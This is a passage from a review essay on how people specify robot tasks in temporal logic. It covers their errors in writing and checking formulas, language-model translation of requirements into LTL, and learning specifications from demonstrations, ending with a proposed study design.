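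The figures for writing formulas probably overstate how often people get an ordinary short formula wrong. The researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble, and in the group of 57 students, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a reading of the English that the researchers hadn't intended. But each question stated the whole requirement in English, so the figures leave out errors caused by forgetting a rule.

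### Red in exactly one state

One question asked for a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A typical wrong answer was

F(red AND X G NOT red).

This formula is wrong because it assumes that F ("eventually") means "the first time the light comes on", when F can be satisfied at any later step. Suppose the light is on at step 1, off at step 2, on at step 3 and off from then on. The formula accepts this trace because the light is on at step 3 and never comes on again, even though it was also on at step 1. A correct formula is NOT red U (red AND X G NOT red), which requires the light to stay off until the only time it comes on. Two of the formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

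The wrong formula is underconstrained, as were many of the other wrong formulas. When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out a G, either at the front of the formula or around part of it. Without a G at the front, a rule meant for every step applies only to the first one, as in the earlier learned formula "NOT danger". Missing or misplaced G operators and other kinds of underconstraint account for about half of the labels the researchers attached to wrong formulas.

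Misunderstanding "until" can instead make a formula overfit. Many participants thought that p U q allows q never to happen, and this belief explains 40 of the 82 trace errors. Someone who wants no bowl on the table before the plate, but doesn't mind if neither arrives, might write "NOT bowl U plate". That formula also requires a plate, so it rejects a table that stays empty.

The until operator (U) is difficult even for people who study these mistakes. Some students wrote G red U NOT red, which Greenman and colleagues describe as a formula that no trace can satisfy. But any trace in which the light is off at the first step satisfies it, because U then requires nothing of its left-hand side. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later found that people, including experts, also make mistakes in LTLf (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*).

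### Would a reader notice what an inferred formula allows?

Someone who checks an inferred formula has to work out whether it accepts anything they would reject, which takes more than putting it into English. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems).

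Each participant saw 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case had a map and an STL specification that limited the robot's movements. The robot won if it avoided its opponents and brought the flag home. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it.

Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

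The symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length of the specification or how deeply its operators were nested. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

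Participants also tended to approve specifications. They usually judged valid ones correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

Reviewers with this habit are particularly likely to miss underconstrained formulas. A reviewer who reads formula A, "F bowl", may think of "plate, bowl", see that A accepts it, and approve. They will notice the missing rule only if they think of an execution like "bowl" alone, which A also accepts. Finding one good execution that an inferred formula accepts is hardly any evidence that the formula is correct, because the learner chose the formula to fit good executions.

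The experiment didn't measure whether people notice overfit formulas. Formula C, which bans forks, would count as valid here because every execution it accepts is acceptable. People may spot superfluous rules more easily than missing ones, since they can read the ban on forks in C, while A doesn't mention a plate at all. This would need to be tested.

Researchers who build learners have mostly assumed that people can read the formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable or transparent, and none had tested that claim on anyone besides its own authors.

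### Does showing one's work help?

If people approve a formula after finding one good plan, making them look harder might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people in a simpler game, where the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near its opponents. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

Two groups had to draw trajectories before judging whether a specification was valid. They had to produce three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing trajectory that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software checked each trajectory against the specification and rejected those that violated it. A control group answered without having to draw trajectories.

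| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because there were now two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but each group had only 13 to 15 members after Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up. Based on the published averages and spreads, drawing with feedback could plausibly have changed accuracy by anything from a 6-point drop to a 16-point gain. The exercise took twice as long and didn't make people reliable, but it could still have a moderate benefit.

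The trajectories from the group without feedback help explain why. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. These were good plans, but finding them didn't show that the specification was valid. People who correctly rejected an invalid specification more often supported their answer with a trajectory that the specification didn't allow, so some of the correct answers came with faulty reasons.

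The approval bias didn't clearly reappear in this experiment, where a specification's validity had no significant effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that approving took more work in two of the groups, which had to draw three trajectories to approve a specification and only one to reject it. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from one experiment, which found a strong effect.

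Neither experiment trained people to check specifications beyond a short introduction. People with more general experience in formal methods were slightly more accurate in the first experiment, but experience had no significant effect in the second, which included few experts. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that drills learners on the mistakes they tend to make. Reviewers might benefit more from practice at looking for bad plans. One of Hurley's participants did this unprompted, by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it.

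Software can also look for the bad plans. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people trajectories that only just satisfy the formula, since these are likely to include the doubtful cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates a standard for testing automated driving into STL, reports that a tool for generating example traces helped even the paper's own authors, who have a background in logic. This is encouraging, but it is one team's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

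### Can a language model write the formula instead?

People could avoid writing formulas by describing the task in English and having a language model translate it. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 306 requirements from Greenman's study and 141 from textbooks. They gave the language models the atomic propositions and used a model checker, a program that can compare formulas exactly, to decide whether each translation meant the same as the reference formula.

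Averaged over all models and prompts, only 24% of outputs succeeded. About half of the outputs weren't valid formulas, which accounts for much of the failure. Results improved when the models built each formula from Python objects, one for each operator, instead of writing it as text. The best combination of model and prompt reached 72%.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the list goes back to GPT-3.5, so the average says little about what current models can do. Danso and colleagues also ran a newer model, Claude 4.5, on 56 of the requirements from Greenman's study. Their percentages make it possible to work out which way its errors went:

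| Prompt | Correct | Underconstrained | Overfit | Both | Could not be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 25 | 14 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Three examples | 28 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| No examples, one chance to revise | 27 | 14 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Without examples, the model produced more than three times as many purely underconstrained formulas as purely overfit ones. Danso and colleagues' main results show a similar but smaller imbalance, which by their own definitions is a tendency to under-specify, although they interpret it as a tendency to over-specify. A user biased towards approving formulas would have trouble catching these errors.

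Results in other recent work are similar but vary widely. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 real aerospace requirements without examples. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English had a less consistent effect. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) calls the accuracy of current models "already practically significant", though subtle errors of meaning remain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

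Danso and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace people here. For short requirements, a good current model may well make fewer mistakes than the students, although none of these studies compares the two on equal terms. But even a perfect translator would only remove translation errors. If someone asks for "a bowl on the table" but forgets to mention the plate, the correct translation is F bowl, which is formula A. The person still has to discover that A allows too much. Showing them the formula in English probably won't be enough, since English text didn't improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment.

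### How well do people judge a concrete trace?

Active learners ask people about traces instead of formulas. The low error rates for traces in Greenman's study offer limited support for this approach because the participants compared each trace with a formula they were given. A person who answers a membership query compares the trace with what they want. They can't forget a G or misread a U, but they can overlook an event or be unsure of their own preference.

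The low rates may also hold only for simple cases. Greenman's traces had five states and three lights, and most of the formulas had only a few operators. Hurley's specifications contained 43 to 97 symbols, and 34% of the trajectories that people drew without feedback failed to satisfy them, although some of those people made little effort. Mendoza et al. (2026), whose system has people choose among machine-written formulas, say that traces covering a full specification often involve many variables and are "complex and difficult to assess".

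People seem to show an approval bias here too. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's trace data and found that people had more difficulty with traces that violated the formula than with traces that satisfied it. This may be largely due to the misunderstanding of "until", since anyone who thinks p U q doesn't require q will accept traces they should reject. If so, the bias needn't carry over to questions without formulas.

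Very little is known about those questions. In the robot-teaching study described earlier, people's answers were good enough for the robots to pass their tests, but the researchers had told participants what the rule was. Chia, Kang and Timperley point out in *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* that two people may disagree about whether a trace is safe, and one person may change their mind, but they offer no data on how often this happens. To find out, researchers could ask people to choose their own rules for a task, label runs of it, and label the same runs again a week later.

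## Does inference reduce the author's error or move it into the demonstrations?

Teaching by demonstration spares people the mistakes of writing formulas. But they still have to make at least six choices before a learner can return one, and each can open a gap between the formula and what the person meant:

| Choice | Typical mistake | Resulting error | Can more data of the same kind correct it? |
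|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions | Leaving out an object that matters | Underconstrained, and also overfit if the learner substitutes a related proposition | No |
| Labelling function | Counting a plate as placed when it is half off the table | Either | No, because new data pass through the same function |
| Template or size limit | Making it too narrow for the rule | Either | No, although the learner may report that nothing fits |
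| Prior | Giving the right formula too little weight | Either | Yes, if its weight isn't zero and the data vary |
| Situations to demonstrate | Showing only everyday ones | Overfit if a habit looks like a rule, underconstrained if a hazard never comes up | No, the learner needs different situations |
| Labels | Accepting a bad trace or rejecting a good one | Underconstrained in the first case, overfit in the second | Occasional slips yes, repeated misjudgements no |

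Someone who writes a formula by hand also has to choose propositions and a labelling function, so inference doesn't add those choices. The designer of the learner usually picks the template and the prior. The user picks the situations and the labels instead of writing the operators.

### Rules that people follow but don't state

Suppose someone wants B but writes only "F bowl" (formula A), because laying the plate first seems too obvious to mention. Nothing in A reveals the omission. A learner that is unsure whether the bowl alone is acceptable can show the person that trace. The person then only has to judge the case, not think of it, and Greenman and colleagues' students found judging a trace much easier than writing a formula.

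In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people eight pictures of coloured objects packed in a box. The pictures all followed the same 12 rules, which the participants had to work out for themselves. Each person then packed eight boxes following the patterns they had noticed, described those patterns in English, and wrote them in a logic they had just learned.

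The program inferred a specification from each person's boxes. It kept a candidate rule if all eight boxes satisfied it and random placement would have had less than a 5% chance of doing the same. On average, the three methods captured this share of the original rules:

| Rules (three of each kind) | Inferred from the boxes | Described in English | Written in logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour lies north or east of which | 100% | 94% | 83% |
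| Objects of one colour touch each other | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Objects sit in corners formed by walls or other objects | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |

Demonstrations conveyed about 11 of the 12 rules, compared with seven for English and three for logic. The last row is the best evidence I know of for inference, because hardly anyone mentioned that the objects belong in the box, yet most people's boxes showed it.

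The comparison favours the demonstrations, though. The participants were copying pictures, so the researchers had already done the hard part of choosing examples that displayed the rules. Someone who copies carefully can reproduce a rule without noticing it or wanting it. The table also counts only missing rules, and Cuellar and colleagues don't report how many superfluous rules the program inferred. Some could have passed by chance, because the program checked about 49,000 candidates per person with a 5% cutoff for each.

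Participants also rated two new arrangements, one generated from the inferred specification and one from their own formula. They agreed that the first matched the patterns in their boxes and disagreed that the second did. But an overfit specification would get a high rating, because it produces arrangements that look like the demonstrations. The logic also describes a finished arrangement, with no "before" or "until", so the result may not apply to temporal rules.

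### An object without a proposition

Suppose the person also wants no wine glass on the table. The designer has supplied propositions for the plate, the bowl and the fork, but not the glass. If the robot lays the plate, the glass and then the bowl, the trace is the same as if it had laid only the plate and then the bowl, because placing the glass doesn't change any proposition.

Every formula is therefore either true of both executions or false of both. Candidate formulas can't differ on whether the glass matters, so a learner that bases its questions on differences between candidates will never ask about it. If the learner shows the teacher the trace "plate, bowl", the teacher pictures a table without a glass and says yes. A hundred demonstrations without a glass don't help either, because they leave the same traces as a hundred with one.

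The omission can surface by accident. If the robot puts down a glass while performing a query, the teacher will reject an execution whose trace they accepted earlier. Roy and Huang's program would then have no formula that fits both answers, and a learner that tolerates noise would treat one of them as a mistake. An attentive designer might realise that something is missing, but couldn't tell what from the labels. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem in their work on interactive training by assuming that the propositions are known and sufficient, and that the teacher's assessments are perfect.

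Writing a specification directly makes a missing proposition easier to notice. Someone who tries to write "never a glass" will look for the proposition and find that it doesn't exist, but someone who demonstrates the rule by leaving the glass in the cupboard gets no such warning.

### Habits in an unchanged scene

Even when the propositions are right, people's demonstrations may lack the variety a learner needs. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, tested this with 20 students who had little experience of robotics or temporal logic. Each steered a simulated robot to four coloured diamonds while avoiding two rectangles. The task had four versions, with different rules about the order of the diamonds, and five students did each version. Each student gave ten demonstrations under each of three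 conditions, for a total of 600.

In the first condition, the scene never changed. When the task had no ordering rule, the students still gave very similar demonstrations, and the Bayesian learner inferred an order that wasn't required. It also failed to settle on the right formula when the only ordering rule was blue before green. When the rule fixed the entire order, the unchanged scene caused no trouble, because there were no other valid orders for the students' habits to leave out.

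Moving the regions at random between demonstrations helped. A third method, which chose the new positions deliberately, did better still:

1. The program finds the orderings it currently believes in most strongly, and picks a sequence of diamonds that contradicts them.
2. It places the rectangles, a starting point and the last diamond in the sequence, and plans a short path between the start and that diamond.
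3. It places the other diamonds along the path in the chosen order.

A student who is free to visit the diamonds in any order will now probably follow the new sequence, because it is the shortest. If they take a detour to keep the old order, that is evidence that the order matters. With this method, the learner reached a low error within ten demonstrations on all four tasks.

So the students' habits caused the overfit formulas, and changing the scene corrected the formulas without any change in the students. But the program could only rearrange regions it already had propositions for. The students had also received the rule in writing, so the experiment doesn't test whether people demonstrate a rule well when they have never put it into words.

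### Showing a task and doing it

People who know they are teaching may choose better examples without help. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first published in 2016, model a teacher who imagines what an observer will conclude. The teacher picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to

(the observer's probability for the right answer after seeing it)^α,

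where a larger α means a more deliberate choice. To teach "even numbers", for instance, such a teacher would prefer 2, 18 and 202 to 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit.

To apply the model to table setting, suppose the observer considers A, B, C and D equally likely at first and assumes that the demonstrator picks at random among acceptable executions. After seeing "plate, bowl", the observer gives B a probability of 15%. After any of the three acceptable executions with a fork, the observer gives B 73%, because C and D forbid forks. With α = 1, the teacher therefore shows "plate, bowl" only 6% of the time and each of the others 31% of the time. Someone laying the table with as little effort as possible would do "plate, bowl" every time.

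Ho and colleagues found this kind of difference in people. In one experiment, participants walked across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. Those just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to a partner visited more kinds of safe tile and went back and forth between them. The people showing the task returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it. A standard algorithm for learning rewards learned more accurately from the people showing the task, even though it was built on the assumption that everyone was just doing it.

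But people don't always teach this way. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), most participants asked to teach by demonstration played for the highest score. Their scores didn't differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and their less successful rounds showed no clear teaching strategy. A designer can't assume users will give informative demonstrations just because they know a robot is watching.

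Recent studies of novices mostly concern imitation learning, in which a robot copies movements without inferring a formula, and they suggest that novices often fail to complete the task they are demonstrating. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlling a robot remotely succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts with the ordinary display and 441 of 600 with a clearer one, while experts succeeded in 360 of 400. Someone would have to discard the failed attempts before giving the demonstrations to a learner that treats them all as correct.

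Imitation learning also benefits from consistent demonstrations, whereas a formula learner may need varied ones. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of varying skill was less successful than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator. Shaky movements don't harm a formula learner as long as the labelling function labels them correctly, but if the fork is always placed last, the learner may infer a formula that requires that order.

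Variety in the surroundings seems to help both kinds of learner. *EgoVerse* (2026) varied the number of people and scenes in its training data while keeping the amount of data fixed, and found that adding scenes improved predictions in new settings most reliably. People can also learn to demonstrate better. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), novices practised with visual cues and kept the skill once the cues were gone, including on tasks two months later. On a task with an obstacle, their demonstrations became more useful while still covering both routes around it. Each group in that study had only ten people, and none of these studies measured whether a learner could recover a rule.

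### The smallest lesson that teaches B

Machine teaching turns the learning problem around. It starts from a known target and a known learner, and looks for the smallest set of examples that leads the learner to the target. For B, the answer depends on the candidates and on how the learner chooses among them:

| Candidate formulas | What the learner does | Smallest lesson |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | Keeps every formula that fits | Accept "plate, fork, bowl", reject "bowl, plate" |
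| All combinations of 12 simple clauses | Keeps every formula that fits | Accept "plate, bowl" and "fork, plate, bowl", reject "bowl, plate" and "plate" |
| All combinations of 12 simple clauses | Returns the tightest formula that fits | Accept "plate, bowl" and "fork, plate, bowl" |
| All 65,536 ways to divide the executions | Keeps every formula that fits | Label all 16 executions |

Each of the 12 clauses requires an object, forbids an object, or puts one object before another. In the second row, the two acceptable executions together rule out every superfluous clause, and both are necessary. Only "plate, bowl" shows that the fork isn't required, and only "fork, plate, bowl" shows that the plate needn't come before the fork.

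The two rejections rule out formulas that are too loose. Rejecting "bowl, plate" eliminates E, which requires the plate and the bowl in either order. Rejecting the plate alone eliminates the formula that consists only of "NOT bowl U plate", which doesn't require a bowl. No single rejection can eliminate both formulas, because any execution that satisfies both also satisfies B.

A learner that returns the tightest formula needs no rejections, so two well-chosen demonstrations are enough. A person who picks at random among the four acceptable executions needs 13 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of including those two, and a person who always does "plate, bowl" will never include both.

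The same lesson can fail with a different learner. Suppose the learner assumes that people do the least work the rule allows, and that every placement takes equal effort. Any formula that accepts "plate, bowl" can be satisfied in two placements, so the fork in "fork, plate, bowl" looks like wasted effort. Unless the learner tolerates at least 50% more effort than necessary, no formula explains both demonstrations. A teacher who adds a fork to show that forks are allowed therefore violates the learner's main assumption.

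In *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) built a program that chooses teaching demonstrations for much larger sets of candidate tasks. It starts with two demonstrations of the target task and uses DISS, the search method described earlier, to find other tasks that would explain them. It then looks for two demonstrations that are likely under the target task but unlikely under the others, and repeats.

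In a study with 250 people, one group saw the program's lessons and the other saw ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks. Participants then judged whether new sequences of colours followed the rules. The lessons helped on two tasks with conditional rules, such as having to visit one colour after stepping on another. They made no significant difference on two tasks with a fixed sequence of colours, which ordinary demonstrations already showed clearly. Conditional rules are harder to learn from ordinary demonstrations because an efficient demonstrator often avoids triggering the condition.

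Machine teaching can't solve the original problem, since the program needs the target formula before it can choose demonstrations to teach it. It may be more useful after a learner has inferred a formula, when a program could choose demonstrations that make the formula's meaning clear to the person who has to approve it.

### Writing part of the rule

Some rules are easy to state but hard to demonstrate. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of keeping a hand below a certain speed when something fragile is nearby. Conveying that rule could take many demonstrations, because the learner has to see the hand move both with and without fragile objects around. Their system lets an expert demonstrate a movement and then add a written rule, such as "don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl".

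The system trains a neural network to stay close to the demonstration while reducing a penalty that reaches zero only when the movement satisfies the rule. A second process searches for small changes to the starting conditions that would make the robot break the rule, and the network trains on those cases too. This is meant to make the rule hold beyond the demonstrated situation, but the search covers only similar situations, and the expert still has to remember the rule and write it correctly.

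Zhang and colleagues let the user restrict the formula instead of the movement. In their example of two processes competing for a resource, every run satisfies the trivial formula about the first instruction, so adding correct runs needn't rule it out. But the user can ask for a formula that begins with G, contains no other temporal operator and refers to the two critical sections (the stretches of code that use the resource) as much as possible. The tool, ATLAS, then returns a formula that requires the processes never to be in their critical sections at the same time.

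That is the right rule, but the user supplied most of it by knowing to ask for a permanent rule about the two critical sections. Zhang and colleagues intend the tool mainly for experts and for people who build other tools. It may suit these users to supply the subject and general form of a rule and have the program fill in the details.

A short written statement can also replace demonstrations. If the person who wants B states that the fork doesn't matter, the learner can drop every clause that mentions it. The tightest combination of the remaining clauses that fits "plate, bowl" is B, so one demonstration is enough. The risk, as with the wrong hints in Roy and Huang's experiment, is that the fork does matter and the learner never asks about it.

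### A comparison that would decide the question

Cuellar and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, but a decisive one would have to let participants choose the temporal rules themselves. If researchers supply the rule, participants can't forget part of it, and forgetting is one of the main errors that inference might prevent.

Each participant could plan two similar tasks, such as laying a table and packing a bag, then write the rule for one and teach the other by demonstration. Half would write first, and the task they wrote a rule for would be assigned at random. Both methods should get equal time and good tools. The writers would have a language model to translate their English and a program to show them executions that their formula accepts. The teachers would choose which situations to demonstrate, then answer the learner's questions. In *Active Robot Curriculum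 Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people made a similar choice, picking the starting positions for ten demonstrations they thought would help the robot most.

To find out what participants really wanted, the researchers would ask them to judge videos of complete executions. A person can judge all 16 executions possible with three objects, but five objects allow 326, so the researchers would need a sample that includes the plans a robot would choose under each formula. They would use videos because these show the glass even if no proposition represents it. Participants should judge some videos again a week later and discuss any contradictions, since otherwise the study would treat their mistakes as correct judgments. Some videos should come from a second setting that nobody had demonstrated, with rare hazards chosen by someone else.

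The researchers should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected executions separately. If the inferred formulas make fewer errors of both kinds in both settings, inference reduces the author's error. If they do so only in the familiar setting, the error has moved into the choice of situations to demonstrate. If they accept fewer bad executions but reject more good ones, inference has replaced errors from forgotten rules with errors from accidental ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on the robot's task.
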